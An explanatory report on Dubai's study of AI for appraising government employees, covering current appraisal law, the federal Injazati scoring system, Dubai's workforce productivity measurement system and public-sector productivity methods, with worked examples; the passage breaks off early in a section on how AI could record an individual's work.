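# Dubai's study of AI for assessing government employees' performance

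## What did Dubai say it is exploring, and what is undecided?

The Dubai Government Human Resources Department (DGHR), which sets personnel policy for Dubai's government entities, is studying whether artificial intelligence could help with the annual appraisal of government employees. Its director general, Abdullah Al Falasi, described the idea to reporters on 23 November 2026, at the department's second Human Resources Forum of the year. He said AI might measure employees' productivity and document their achievements more precisely, which might reduce disagreements between employees and their direct managers about the result, but that the idea was still under study. DGHR has not adopted the idea or announced a tool, data source or date.

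The fullest account of the remarks is Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقيّم أداء موظفي حكومة دبي* ("AI assesses the performance of Dubai government employees", 2026). Khalil (2026) gives a second account in *إنتاجية أدق وخلافات أقل مع المدير* ("More exact productivity and fewer disagreements with the manager"), published in the daily Emarat Al Youm. Al Falasi was answering that newspaper's question on the sidelines of the forum, so his words are best read as an official's description of unfinished work rather than the launch of a programme.

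The number of employees concerned is unclear, since Al Falasi gave no headcount in Al Bayan's account. Emarat Al Youm's *«الموارد البشرية لحكومة دبي» تواصل تمكين المواهب الوطنية وتوسيع مساراتها المهنية* (2026) reports that 34 government entities shared the Dubai Government platform at a careers fair in September, which gives some idea of the number of employers.

### A revision that went back to the start

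DGHR had already spent about two years revising its performance management system, meaning the rules for setting targets, reviewing work, rating it and acting on the rating. According to Khalil, AI then advanced so quickly that the department started the study over.

Dubai spent two years studying its performance management system as a whole, then restarted the work because of AI. In Al Bayan's account, Al Falasi did not say what the earlier work had produced or how much of it DGHR will keep. AI is still changing quickly, so a design that DGHR settles on next year could look dated by the time every entity is using it. Rules that define fair evidence but leave the choice of software open would stay current longer than rules written around a particular product. DGHR has not indicated which kind it is writing.

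### What Al Falasi hopes AI could do

A performance appraisal is a periodic judgement of one employee's work, usually made by their direct manager, that ends in a rating. Output is what the work produces, such as permits issued, and outcome is what changes for people as a result. Productivity is output divided by the resources used to produce it, and it can be calculated for an employee, a service or a whole organisation.

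A hypothetical permit officer who decides 400 applications in 160 working hours has a productivity of 2.5 decisions an hour. If the officer stops reading the attachments, that figure may rise to 4, but outcomes such as safe buildings or shops that open on time may get worse. A manager's appraisal is supposed to take account of both productivity and outcomes.

Al Falasi hopes for more exact measurement, but that depends on what DGHR would measure, and he did not define productivity in either report. Al Bayan reports that AI would be used to measure an employee's productivity. Khalil's text uses an Arabic word closer to "putting to use", although its headline refers to more exact productivity. The difference is probably loose wording, but counting completed transactions and judging how well someone spends their time are different measurements that need different data.

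He also hopes for better proof of what employees have achieved, presumably because an annual appraisal relies on a manager and an employee remembering twelve months of work. A record kept during the year could show work that the manager never saw or that both have forgotten. It might help most in jobs whose results are hard to count, where an employee's best work in a year may have been settling a dispute between two departments.

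On this view, better measurement and records would reduce disagreements between employees and managers. That holds for disputes about facts. If an employee says she finished a project in March and her manager remembers it as June, a dated record settles it. A record helps much less when they agree on the date but differ over whether the work was difficult or good, and a more detailed one could even give them more to argue about. Both newspapers report Al Falasi as saying only that AI "may" reduce disagreement, and Al Bayan reports no trial or figures in support.

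He did not say what kind of AI he had in mind either. He may have meant a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can summarise, compare and score written material. An LLM could read a year of project notes and draft a list of achievements. The word "AI" in the November reports could also refer to software that counts transactions and flags unusual totals, which has different faults.

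### Rights, law, skills and hiring

Al Falasi spoke about employees' rights in general terms. Khalil reports that the forum was considering how to protect those rights, and what employees' obligations and working environment should be once AI is in use. Al Bayan adds that participants discussed how legislation could keep up with the technology and support its use in organising employees' time and duties, while preserving their rights. Software that organises a person's working day needs information about how that person spends it, and the same information could later be used as evidence in an appraisal. Al Falasi did not say whether DGHR would allow that. He called for governance of AI in employment decisions and in appraisal, and promised that employees would keep their existing routes of appeal.

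He said employees who use AI will need curiosity and the ability to ask the right question, analyse data critically and handle the tools well, because the quality of a result depends on whether the employee understands the problem and checks what the AI produces. DGHR encourages staff to learn and experiment with AI within set limits. Employees' use of AI complicates the measurement he hopes for. If an employee drafts a report with an AI tool in an hour instead of a day, output per hour rises, and someone has to decide how much of the gain to credit to the employee.

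DGHR already has a research project with the American University in Dubai on employees' readiness to adopt generative AI tools, according to Gulf Today's *Dubai study to find out how ready govt staff are for AI* (2025). That project is separate from the appraisal study and does not cover whether AI should rate employees.

AI is already used in hiring. Al Falasi pointed to a platform that the Emirati Human Resources Development Council in Dubai launched at the latest careers fair. It analyses job seekers' CVs, helps improve them, suggests suitable openings and maps where the jobs are. He said there have also been trials in which AI compares candidates for a post, but insisted that people must remain part of the selection, now and in the future. Al Bayan reports that commitment only for hiring and gives no equally direct statement about appraisal.

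### From the June forum to November

DGHR had been discussing AI in personnel work more broadly for several months before the November remarks. In June it held the first of two linked forums, titled "HR in the Agentic Age". Agentic AI means systems that can carry out a task across several steps of a workflow, rather than only answering a question as an ordinary chatbot does. DGHR's press release on Zawya, *Dubai Government Human Resources Department leads strategic dialogue*, gives the slogan as "Agents at Work. Humans in Charge. Policy as Guide." Al Falasi told the forum that AI could analyse information and make recommendations but "cannot replace human judgement or assume responsibility for decisions".

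DGHR also presented a white paper in June on governing agentic AI in government HR systems, and ran a "Policy Lab" session to collect participants' recommendations. The paper sets out opportunities, risks and governance requirements, according to Gulf News' *DGHR forum explores how Agentic AI is transforming jobs, public-sector decision-making*. DGHR calls it a reference framework, which makes it a guide to the department's thinking rather than a binding regulation.

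In late October, Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government authority, held a workshop with DGHR for HR directors and specialists on agentic and generative AI in government HR systems. Al Bayan's *«دبي الرقمية» تستشرف مستقبل الموارد البشرية الحكومية* (2026) reports that participants reviewed AI uses already running in government entities, picked priorities and discussed steps towards a roadmap. Khalifa Al Marri, who heads shared government services at Digital Dubai, wanted entities to move from exploring possibilities to practical uses that they could expand. Iman Saleh bin Khatem, who heads policies and programmes at DGHR, argued for redesigning HR processes with AI to make them faster and more consistent across entities. She expected the results to feed into the November forum. Neither official mentioned appraisal in that report, though consistency between entities would also be desirable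 in a rating system.

The General Secretariat of Dubai's Executive Council organised the other October event, a seminar on measuring government productivity. According to Emarat Al Youm's *المجلس التنفيذي بدبي ينظم ندوة لقياس الإنتاجية الحكومية* (2026), it covered how to use the measurements to improve performance and plan staffing. The seminar was about the productivity of organisations. Dubai's existing Workforce Productivity Measurement System also measures productivity at that level, by relating staff and spending to service outputs.

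About 200 to 250 HR leaders and specialists from government and private employers were expected at the second forum on 23 November. Al Bayan's *ملتقى «موارد بشرية حكومة دبي» يبحث إعادة تشكيل مستقبل العمل بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists the programme's four themes: AI and the quality of working life, trust and governance, career growth, and keeping up with rapid change. Appraisal was not a theme, but the governance sessions covered fairness, transparency, the protection of employees' data, and human oversight of decisions that affect careers. Any AI-assisted appraisal would have to meet all of these requirements, so the forum was relevant to the study even where speakers were discussing other uses of AI.

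### How the press reported it

Dubai is still studying the use of AI in its system for assessing government employees, according to the first paragraph of Al Bayan's report. The report's headline, written in the present tense, gives the impression that AI is already assessing them. The same reporter's English version, *Dubai explores using AI to assess government employee performance* (Al-Washahi, 2026), has the more accurate title.

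Something similar happened in August, when Dubai adopted the productivity system. The National's *Dubai Government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (2026) mentions employees in its headline, but the official statement it quotes is about government entities tracking indicators and comparing resources with outputs. Neither report shows that Dubai started monitoring individuals in August or began rating them by AI in November, although the two headlines together could suggest both.

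The November coverage also comes largely from Dubai-based outlets relaying one official's remarks at one event. Al Bayan is published by Dubai Media, the Dubai government's media company, and the English version on the news site Emirates 24|7 shares Al Bayan's reporter. Khalil's report is more useful as a check because he asked the question himself, and it agrees with Al Bayan on the main points: the two years of work, the restart, the hopes and the phrase "under study". That agreement is good evidence of what Al Falasi said, but not that the idea would work. Al Bayan quotes no employee, outside researcher or manager who would have to use such a system.

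In the follow-up article *5 تحديات أمام اختيار الموظف المناسب في حكومة دبي* (Ali, 2026), HR managers at the forum described their difficulties in finding staff, mainly a shortage of professional certificates, and some proposed using AI to match candidates with vacancies. Khamis Butti Al Muhairi, who runs human resources at Dubai Customs, said each entity should work out where AI is useful to it according to the nature of each job. This also applies to appraisal, because a customs inspector and a policy analyst leave very different records of their work, and one measure is unlikely to suit both.

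### What DGHR has not disclosed

The open matters include most of what an employee would want to know.

- The tool and its supplier. DGHR has not said whether it would buy a product, build one or add functions to the HR software that entities already use. SAP, which sells HR software, and LinkedIn both sent speakers to the June forum, but that is no sign of a contract.
- The data. AI could draw on agreed targets, transaction logs, documents, customer feedback, messages or employees' own descriptions of their work. Al Falasi named none of these. Of all the missing details this one probably matters most to employees, since it determines how closely the system would watch them.
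- A pilot. DGHR has announced no test, and so there is no word on which entities or jobs would go first, or on what result would persuade the department to stop.
- The timetable. The study has no published end date, and DGHR has not promised to publish its findings.
- The role of AI in the rating itself.

A rating is AI-assisted if a person decides it after seeing evidence, a draft or a score that AI produced, and automated if it takes effect without a person's own judgement. Most of DGHR's public statements point towards AI-assisted ratings. In his June speech, Al Falasi reserved judgement and responsibility for people, and he also insisted on a human presence in hiring. The November programme included human oversight of career decisions.

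One of Al Falasi's remarks, however, taken literally, allows for decisions made by AI. According to Al Bayan's paraphrase, he promised that grievance procedures would remain whether an official or AI made the decision. He may only have meant to reassure employees that they could appeal in any case, and a reporter's paraphrase of a spoken answer is weak evidence. An AI-assisted rating seems more likely than an automated one, but DGHR has published no rule that excludes the latter.

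## How are government employees in Dubai appraised now?

Direct managers in Dubai's government entities appraise their staff every year under rules that took effect in January 2019. These are presumably the rules that DGHR has spent two years revising.

The legal basis is Law No. 8 of 2018, the Government of Dubai's *قانون إدارة الموارد البشريّة لحكومة دبي رقم (8) لسنة 2018* (2018). It covers civilian employees, Emirati and foreign, from recruitment to the end of their service. Its only article on appraisal is short. It requires every entity to apply the performance management system approved by the chairman of Dubai's Executive Council, and to measure employees' performance by reference to the entity's strategic goals and the performance of its units. A separate resolution sets out the procedures.

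DGHR therefore cannot adopt a new appraisal system on its own. Its director general may issue implementing decisions and procedural guides, but the system itself needs the chairman's approval. An AI tool that drafted a summary of the year's work for a manager to read might need only a new guide. A tool that produced the rating would change the system, so it would probably need the chairman's approval.

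### The annual cycle

Executive Council Resolution No. 39 of 2018 sets out the appraisal procedures. Gulf News' *Hamdan issues resolution on performance system* lists five phases: performance planning, periodic review, evaluation, "budgeting and adjustment of scores", and rewards and recognition. "Budgeting" is probably a mistranslation, since the Arabic word for balancing can also mean a budget. The phase is probably calibration, in which senior staff compare ratings across teams and adjust those that look too generous or too harsh.

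The resolution links each employee's targets to those of the entity. The direct manager must keep to the timetable and discuss the result with the employee objectively and openly. A committee appointed by the entity's director general reviews each unit's evaluations and discusses them with managers. Gulf News does not report whether the committee can overrule a manager.

The resolution does not apply to temporary staff, and an employee who is away for more than six months for a valid reason receives a "satisfactory" rating by default. Chief executives have a separate system, in which DGHR prepares the appraisal reports and submits them to the Executive Council, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves the performance management system for Dubai Government CEOs*.

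The 2018 law names three ratings: "does not meet expectations", "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations". There is probably at least one higher rating, because the law requires at least "exceeds expectations" for some benefits.

Resolution No. 39 was due to appear in the Official Gazette, but its text does not seem to be freely available online. Neither the law nor Gulf News' summary gives the relative weight of targets and behaviour, the score needed for each rating, or any limit on the number of high ratings. The federal government has published all of these for its own staff, but its figures cannot be assumed to apply to Dubai's.

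### What a rating affects in Dubai

The consequences of an appraisal are clearer, because most of them are in the law. The chairman of the Executive Council can amend any part of it, so later decisions may have changed what follows.

An employee needs a rating of at least "meets expectations" to qualify for promotion. An entity may consider seniority only when candidates' appraisal results are equal. An ordinary "financial promotion", a raise without a change of job, also requires at least "meets expectations", while an exceptional one requires "exceeds expectations". Emiratis also need "exceeds expectations" to get a scholarship or full-time study leave.

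Routine pay is less closely tied to the rating. Employees receive a periodic increment, but the chairman sets its size and conditions each year, and the law itself does not link it to the rating. Each entity also has its own scheme to reward outstanding achievements or suggestions, with cash payments of up to one month's basic salary, and the law does not mention the annual rating there either. Resolution No. 39 may fill that gap, since Gulf News reports that it aims to set clear criteria for bonuses.

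A low rating can lead to dismissal, and the law treats Emirati and foreign staff very differently. Suppose two accountants in the same office, one foreign and one Emirati, are both rated "does not meet expectations". The ratings become final if the accountants file no grievance or the grievance committee rejects it. Their employer then dismisses the foreign accountant with one or two months' notice, depending on grade, or longer if the contract requires it.

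The Emirati accountant gets a written warning and a six-month development plan. If the accountant has not improved by the end of the plan, the director general may move them to another job, up to two grades lower. The accountant is dismissed only if they again receive "does not meet expectations" in an annual appraisal after the move.

A mistaken rating could therefore end a foreign employee's job after a single appraisal, whether the mistake came from a manager or an AI tool. To judge that risk for a tool, DGHR would need to know how often the tool wrongly placed someone at the bottom of the scale, as well as its average accuracy.

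### Injazati, the federal system

The best-documented recent appraisal system in the UAE is Injazati, Arabic for "my achievements", which covers federal employees. The UAE Cabinet adopted it in November 2025 through *Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first annual ratings are still under way, so it is too early to know how well it works. DGHR has not said that Dubai will follow it.

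The cycle begins between January and March, when each employee and their direct manager agree on three to five targets drawn from the entity's strategic and operational plans. From February to October they hold documented review meetings and can change the targets if priorities shift. In November and December the employee completes a self-assessment, supplies evidence and meets the manager for a final discussion. Senior officials calibrate the ratings in the first three months of the following year.

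Employees under Injazati therefore already document their own achievements, one of the tasks Al Falasi hopes AI could help with. The cabinet resolution does not mention AI. It requires the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR) to provide a digital platform, which calculates the results, according to FAHR's *Performance Management System "Injazati" Procedures Guide for Federal Government Employees* (2026). The guide's instructions for setting targets, reviewing work and scoring it leave every assessment to the employee and the manager.

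### How Injazati scores a year's work

Injazati combines a score for targets with a score for behavioural competencies, meaning the ways of working that the government expects of its staff. The weights depend on the job:

- Leaders: 80% targets and 20% competencies.
- Supervisors, experts, consultants and specialists: 70% and 30%.
- Technical and administrative staff: 60% and 40%.

The second group's competency weight is 30%, as stated in the Arabic original, the UAE Cabinet's *ملحقات قرار مجلس الوزراء رقم (161) لسنة 2025* (2025). FAHR's English translation, *Injazati System* (2025), gives it as 20%, which would make the weights total only 90%. Support staff in the lowest grades are outside this scheme. Their managers assess them on their assigned duties, using criteria such as delivering work on time, initiative and cooperation.

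Each target counts for 10% to 40% of the targets score and has two to five indicators. The software divides the result on each indicator by the planned figure, averages these ratios for each target, multiplies each average by the target's weight and adds up the weighted averages.

FAHR's guide gives the example of an assistant undersecretary whose first target, worth 40%, is to reduce bureaucracy. The official shortened eight of the ten procedures planned (80%), set up six electronic links with other entities instead of the planned five (120%), and abolished two of the three procedures planned (66%). The average is 89%, which adds about 35 points to the targets score.

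The one extra link adds nearly three of those points, offsetting part of the shortfall elsewhere. All of these indicators count outputs, so they do not show whether anyone obtained a permit sooner. An official could meet the last of them by abolishing procedures that hardly anyone used. Software could easily check the counts, but someone would still have to decide whether they were the right things to count.

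For the competencies score, the manager rates the employee on six items, including delivering results, coping with change, customer focus and collaboration. Each rating is proficient (100%), partially proficient (85%) or not proficient (65%), and the score is the average of the six.

Some criteria leave a lot of room for interpretation. For technical and administrative staff, desirable traits include being "objective and logical", and undesirable ones include being "rigid in opinion". If an employee keeps objecting to a plan, one manager could see them as logical and another could see them as rigid.

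The three levels also don't cover every employee. Proficient and partially proficient employees must show no undesirable traits, while those rated not proficient must lack most of the required abilities. An employee who has every required ability and one undesirable trait fits none of the definitions, so the manager has to choose a level.

### One set of scores, two ratings

Two hypothetical federal employees, a specialist and an administrative officer, each score 106% on targets and 90% on competencies. An employee who is proficient on two competency items and partially proficient on the other four gets 90%.

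| | Specialist (70/30) | Administrative officer (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets: 106% | 74.2 | 63.6 |
| Competencies: 90% | 27.0 | 36.0 |
| Total | 101.2% | 99.6% |
| Rating before calibration | Exceeds expectations | Meets expectations |

The specialist is rated one level higher because targets count for more of the specialist's total, and both employees exceeded their targets. The officer's total depends more on the manager's view of the officer's behaviour.

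A small change in that view would close the gap. If the manager moved two of the officer's items from partially proficient to proficient, the competencies score would rise to 95% and the total to 101.6%, which also exceeds expectations, with no change in the officer's output. Moving only one item would give a total of 100.6%, which falls between the published bands of 81–100% and 101–125%, and the cabinet resolution has no rule for rounding it.

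Managers rate competencies on a scale from 65% to 100%, and their judgement can change the total score by up to 14 points for administrative staff, 10.5 for specialists and 7 for leaders. Countable results matter least in the ratings of administrative staff, even though their work, such as handling applications or payments, is often the easiest to count. Leaders' ratings depend most on results, which many other people helped to produce.

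The weights also affect who can reach the top level, which requires a total above 125%. Competencies cannot score more than 100%, so only the targets score can lift the total above that. With 100% for competencies, a leader would need a targets score of just over 131%, a specialist about 136% and an administrative officer about 142%.

Even the targets score depends partly on judgement, because the manager and employee decide at the start of the year how ambitious the targets should be. An officer who agreed to process 1,000 files and finished 1,060 scores 106%. A colleague who agreed to 1,200 and finished 1,140 scores 95%, despite doing more work. The colleague would probably argue that the targets were unfair, and a reliable count of files could not settle whether they were.

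### Calibration, rewards and poor performance

The manager's rating is not final. A section head or department manager reviews it first, followed by an assistant undersecretary and the undersecretary. It then goes to a committee of the entity's most senior officials and its head of human resources. The committee must keep the number of employees at each level within fixed limits.

| Level | Total score | Share of employees | Maximum annual bonus | Promotion in grade |
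|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Exceptional | Over 125% | 0–5% | 2 salaries | One or two grades; three after two years at this level |
| 4. Exceeds expectations | 101–125% | 0–15% | 1.5 salaries | One grade |
| 3. Meets expectations | 81–100% | 60–80% | 1 salary | None |
| 2. Below expectations | 65–80% | 0–15% | None | None |
| 1. Unacceptable | Under 65% | 0–5% | None | None |

The head of an entity may increase the limits for levels 4 and 5 by up to five percentage points each. Employees at level 3 or above can also qualify for a raise, and only those at level 1 lose their periodic increment. Bonuses and promotions depend on the entity's budget, and no rating entitles an employee to them.

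In the example above, the specialist could qualify for promotion to the next grade and the administrative officer could not. Dubai uses a different threshold. Under its 2018 law, anyone who meets expectations can qualify for promotion.

The federal process for poor performance is also slower than the one Dubai's law sets for foreign employees. A federal employee at level 1 receives a written warning and an improvement plan, and has three months to improve. An employee who doesn't improve receives a second and final warning and has three more months, after which the entity may end their employment. FAHR's published steps do not distinguish between Emirati and foreign staff.

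Limits on high ratings can prevent employees' ratings from matching their scores, however accurately performance is measured. Suppose an entity has 200 employees and 45 of them earn totals between 101% and 125%. The normal limit for level 4 is 30 people, so at least 15 of the 45 must receive another rating, almost certainly a lower one. The extra five percentage points would raise the limit to only 40.

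An employee whose rating drops in this way may blame their direct manager, even though the manager recommended the higher rating. An AI-assisted record of the year's work could help the committee choose whom to move down and might make its choice easier to explain, but it would not reduce the number of people who had to be moved down. If Dubai's entities work under similar limits, some of the disputes that Al Falasi hopes to reduce would continue no matter how precisely AI measured the work.

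## What does Dubai's workforce productivity system measure?

Dubai's Workforce Productivity Measurement System compares the services government entities deliver with the staff, hours and money they use to deliver them. DGHR manages the system, which covers 32 entities. Officials have described it as a measure of services and entities, and no published account shows that it scores individual employees.

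### From a pilot to 32 entities

DGHR piloted the system in a few entities in 2020. A steering committee created by Resolution No. 7 of 2023 then developed the method and helped more entities prepare for it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai adopts unified Government Workforce Productivity Measurement System*. In June 2024, DGHR presented the project to HR managers as a source of productivity indicators for entities that provide key services. Dubai Media Office's *DGHR reviews capacity of key projects to improve workforce efficiency in Dubai* lists it alongside separate projects on pay, job design and HR law.

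Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, gave the project its legal basis in September 2025 by issuing Executive Council Resolution No. 67 of 2025. DGHR's announcement of 23 August 2026, which led to the headlines about monitoring employees, was based on that resolution. The announcement mainly reported that the system had reached 32 entities and that the steering committee had finished its work.

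### Who does what

In the first phase, the system compares services delivered with the size of the workforce, total salaries, actual working hours and other data, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues resolution on Workforce Productivity Measurement System*. DGHR and the entities then analyse the results and look for ways to improve efficiency and services. The last phase is an evaluation of the system itself.

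The resolution divides the work among several bodies:

- The General Secretariat of the Executive Council identifies and classifies government services, and approves the data and indicators for them.
- DGHR writes the procedural guide, develops the productivity indicators, reviews the results and recommends improvements. It checks budgets with the Department of Finance.
- Digital Dubai advises on the software, the analysis tools and the links between databases.
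- Each entity lists its services, supplies data on them and on its staff and budget, and acts on the recommendations.

The list of services affects the result, because an entity could multiply its measured output by counting each step of a permit application as a separate service, without issuing more permits. The General Secretariat's approval should make that harder.

Digital Dubai's statistics arm, the Dubai Data and Statistics Establishment, helped to design the method. Its chief executive, Younus Al Nasser, explained the establishment's role at the Executive Council's October 2026 seminar on government productivity. According to Al Bayan, the establishment reviews the method against international standards, develops and approves indicators, and makes sure that data from different entities are comparable. In the clearest public statement of what the system measures, Al Nasser said Dubai's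 approach tracks changes in inputs and outputs for services and government entities.

Tracking changes lets each entity be its own baseline, so nobody has to decide whether Dubai Customs is more productive than Dubai Municipality, which does quite different work.

### What the AI does

The system includes tools that use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. Entities use these tools to track their indicators and examine how resources relate to outputs, as Ata (2026) also reports in *Dubai rolls out single workforce productivity system across 32 government entities*. DGHR has not explained what the software predicts or how accurate it is. The August announcement mentions "millions of data points" but gives no productivity figure for any entity.

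At the seminar, Al Nasser said the next stage would require better data and AI that could help explain what affects productivity and anticipate future needs. This suggests that the present tools are better at showing that productivity has changed than at explaining why. He also wanted the system to measure the economic and social effects of services. Al Falasi called for attention to the quality and effect of outputs as well as their volume, and discussed measuring how much AI adds to productivity. These were aims for the system, and Al Bayan's account includes no results.

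### Does it score individual employees?

Some coverage, including the August headline in The National, makes it sound as if the system measures government employees' performance. Khaleej Times' *Dubai to implement government workforce productivity system in phases* (2025) had reported that the system includes all employees of government entities and the staff of their service contractors. Dubai Media's *Workforce Productivity Measurement System* also describes it as covering government employees and contractors.

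These descriptions probably refer to whose work counts as an input. If a system counted only an entity's own staff, the entity would appear more productive after replacing 20 clerks with 20 contractors, even though the same number of people were doing the work. Including contractors avoids this error and doesn't require scoring them individually.

Neither the official summary of the resolution nor Al Bayan's Arabic text of the August announcement mentions individual scores or the annual appraisal. Three months later, DGHR was still only exploring the use of AI to measure an employee's productivity, according to Al-Washahi. It would have had less reason to do so if its existing system already measured this.

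The evidence is not conclusive, because neither the full resolution nor the procedural guide seems to be freely available. Data on actual working hours presumably come from individual employees' attendance records, so the underlying databases may contain personal data even if the indicators do not. DGHR has not said who can see those records or whether an entity may use them in appraisals.

### How statisticians calculate public-sector productivity

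Dubai has not published its formula. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published a detailed account of its own method, which shows the choices that anyone designing such a system has to make.

A company can add up different products by their prices. A government usually can't, because many of its services are free or have fees that don't reflect their value. The ONS therefore uses the cost of each activity as a substitute for its price. For most services that it can count, the calculation works like this:

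1. Divide the number of times staff performed each activity this year by the number last year.
2. Multiply each ratio by that activity's share of last year's total cost, and add up the results. This gives the output index, in which 1.00 means no change.
3. Calculate an input index in a similar way from labour, purchased goods and services, and capital such as buildings and vehicles.
4. Divide the output index by the input index.

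If output grows by 4% and inputs grow by 1%, productivity rises by about 3%.

For some services, the ONS also adjusts the output index for quality before dividing it by inputs. In healthcare, it considers factors such as survival after hospital procedures, waiting times and patients' experience. In education, it uses measures such as exam results. A hospital that treated more patients but had worse survival rates would get less credit for the extra treatments.

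Quality adjustments based on exam results can also be misleading. *Public sector productivity measurement issues, trends, challenges and outlook* points out that exam results depend partly on pupils' mental well-being, home lives and motivation. A school's results can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with its teaching.

The output of some services is too difficult to count. For defence, and for immigration and citizenship, the ONS assumes that output equals inputs, so measured productivity never changes. It uses this assumption for about a third of the UK's public service output. The output of Dubai's entities that mainly write policy or provide security would be similarly difficult to count, and DGHR has not said how it handles them.

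The UK figures cover service areas such as health and education, which the ONS does not match to individual government departments, and the latest annual figures are usually about two years old. Dubai has a different purpose for its figures. It wants its entities to use them in planning, so it needs more recent figures for much smaller organisations. In a small entity, one unusual project or a few long absences could noticeably change the result.

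### A worked example

Suppose a licensing entity handles permit renewals, which take one hour each, and inspections, which take five. From one period to the next, renewals rise from 10,000 to 11,000, inspections fall from 2,000 to 1,800, and staff numbers fall from 100 to 95.

A simple count of transactions rises 6.7%, from 12,000 in the first period to 12,800 in the second. With 5% fewer staff, productivity appears to rise by about 12% (1.067 ÷ 0.95 = 1.123).

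But the entity has completed more short tasks and fewer long ones. Weighted by the time they take, renewals and inspections each account for 10,000 hours of work in the first period. In the second, renewals account for 11,000 and inspections for 9,000. The total is still 20,000, so output has not changed. Productivity has risen by about 5% only because there are fewer staff (1.00 ÷ 0.95 = 1.053).

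Hours are a reasonable substitute for costs if an hour of each task costs the same. If an hour of inspection costs twice as much as an hour of renewals, because inspectors earn more or need vehicles, inspections get more weight and the gain shrinks to less than 2%. The gain would also almost disappear if inspectors were rushing and a quality measure for inspections fell by 10%.

| Method | Change in output | Change in productivity |
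|---|---|---|
| Simple count | +6.7% | +12.3% |
| Weighted by hours | 0% | +5.3% |
| Weighted by cost, with inspection hours costing twice as much | −3.3% | +1.8% |
| Weighted by hours, with inspection quality down 10% | −4.5% | +0.5% |

Measured productivity also depends on the choice of input. If the remaining 95 employees each worked about 5% longer to cover for the five who left, total hours would not change. Output per employee would still rise by about 5%, but output per hour would stay the same. Dubai's system collects data on both staff numbers and actual hours, so it could detect the difference. DGHR has not explained how it combines these figures with salaries or whether it reports them separately.

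### When removing a procedure lowers productivity

Weights and quality adjustments still leave a problem when the best way to improve a service is to do less of it. Saleh Al Hamouri (2026), of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, argues in *حكومة المستقبل* ("The government of the future") that abolishing a procedure that adds no value can be more productive than automating it. Al Hamouri adds that the government may do more good by no longer asking for a document it already holds than by building a new platform to receive it.

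A productivity index can fall when a service improves. Suppose the licensing entity now makes its permits valid for two years instead of one, and renewals fall from 11,000 to 5,500 as a result. With inspections unchanged at 1,800, weighted output falls by 27.5%, from 20,000 hours to 14,500. If the entity keeps all 95 employees, measured productivity falls by the same percentage, even though businesses file 5,500 fewer applications and are just as well covered by permits.

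The entity could move 26 employees to other work, since there is less to do. Measured productivity would then return to roughly where it started, but the index would still show no gain from a change that saved time for both the public and the government.

Something similar happened in Britain when Universal Credit, a single welfare payment, replaced six separate benefits to remove duplicate work, and one claimant file took the place of several. If statisticians had kept counting files, and all files had cost the same to process, measured productivity could have fallen by up to 86%, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025). To avoid publishing a misleading figure, the ONS stopped using its output measure for social security administration in 2018 and instead assumed that output equalled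 inputs.

The review recommended weighting the affected benefits by how much they pay out rather than by what they cost to administer, so that a file that replaces several others counts for more. The licensing entity could similarly count permits in force each year instead of renewals. Output would then be unchanged after the reform, and moving 26 employees to other work would raise measured productivity by about 38%.

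If a renewal takes an hour of staff time at a counter but ten minutes through an app, a system that treats the two as different services would record a fall in output whenever someone switched to the app. The UK review recommends considering equal weights for services that have the same value but different costs. The ONS already does this for some hospital procedures, which count the same with or without an overnight stay.

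It is unclear whether Dubai makes corrections like these. The General Secretariat can update the list of services, and could remove an abolished procedure from the figures for both years. That would prevent a fall in measured output, but it would not credit the entity for the time it had saved people. This matters in practice because Dubai's entities are under pressure to cut bureaucracy and raise productivity at the same time.

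Al Hamouri's article is a largely favorable opinion piece about Dubai's approach and has no data on how the system treats abolished procedures. The Universal Credit case is stronger evidence that the problem is real.

### Why an entity's result cannot be divided among its staff

In the original example, the entity's weighted output per employee rose by about 5%, from 200 hours to about 211. This is an average, so some employees may have improved a great deal and others not at all.

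Many employees also produce nothing that the system counts. An IT specialist who shortens the renewal form may save other people hundreds of hours without handling any permits. Even an inspection may need a clerk to book it, an inspector to visit the site and an engineer to review the findings. The entity can count one completed inspection but has no obvious way to divide it among the three employees.

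The weights are also a problem because five hours may be a fair average for an inspection across the whole entity but a poor guide to one person's work. Suppose one inspector checks 20 towers at nine hours each, while a colleague checks 90 kiosks at two hours each. Both have worked for 180 hours. At five hours an inspection, the first gets credit for 100 hours and the second for 450, so the second appears four and a half times as productive. Across an entity, such differences largely cancel out as long as the mix of buildings stays much the same.

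Employees may also have no control over much of the change in their entity's productivity. A new law can increase demand for permits, and better software can make everyone faster. Al Hamouri argues for measuring the productivity of the government system as a whole, because an excellent employee stuck in a complicated procedure can achieve only limited results. He wants more attention to shared results, which is hard to reconcile with dividing an entity's figure among its staff. Measuring one person's work would require separate data on that person's tasks and their difficulty.

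An entity's result could still affect individuals indirectly. The 2018 law ties appraisals to the entity's goals, so an entity could adopt a productivity goal and turn it into targets for its managers and their teams, although no published source shows that any entity has done so. At the October seminar, Al Falasi also said the system helps the government direct resources to higher priorities and match employees' skills to suitable jobs. An employee could therefore be moved to another post because of an entity's productivity figures, even if nobody had measured that employee's own productivity.

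## How could AI measure one employee's work and record achievements?

Dubai has not published a design for using AI in appraisals, so this section describes what is technically possible, not what DGHR plans. Software would have to collect records of the work, link them to the employee, identify achievements, compare them with agreed targets and adjust for difficulty. It could then draft a summary or a score for the employee and manager to correct. A mistake at any step can affect the rating.

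### Collecting records and linking them to a person

A government entity already holds much of the data AI could use to measure an employee's work. A permit office's case system shows who opened a file, when it changed hands and who closed it. Documents have version histories, calendars show meetings, messages show who answered whose question, and customers leave ratings and complaints.

The main weakness of all these records is that they miss a lot of work. If an inspector persuades a shopkeeper to clear a blocked fire exit on the spot, the record may say only "passed", while a colleague who sends six emails about a similar exit looks busier. An entity could capture more of this work by reading messages or recording calls, but closer monitoring can itself change how employees work.

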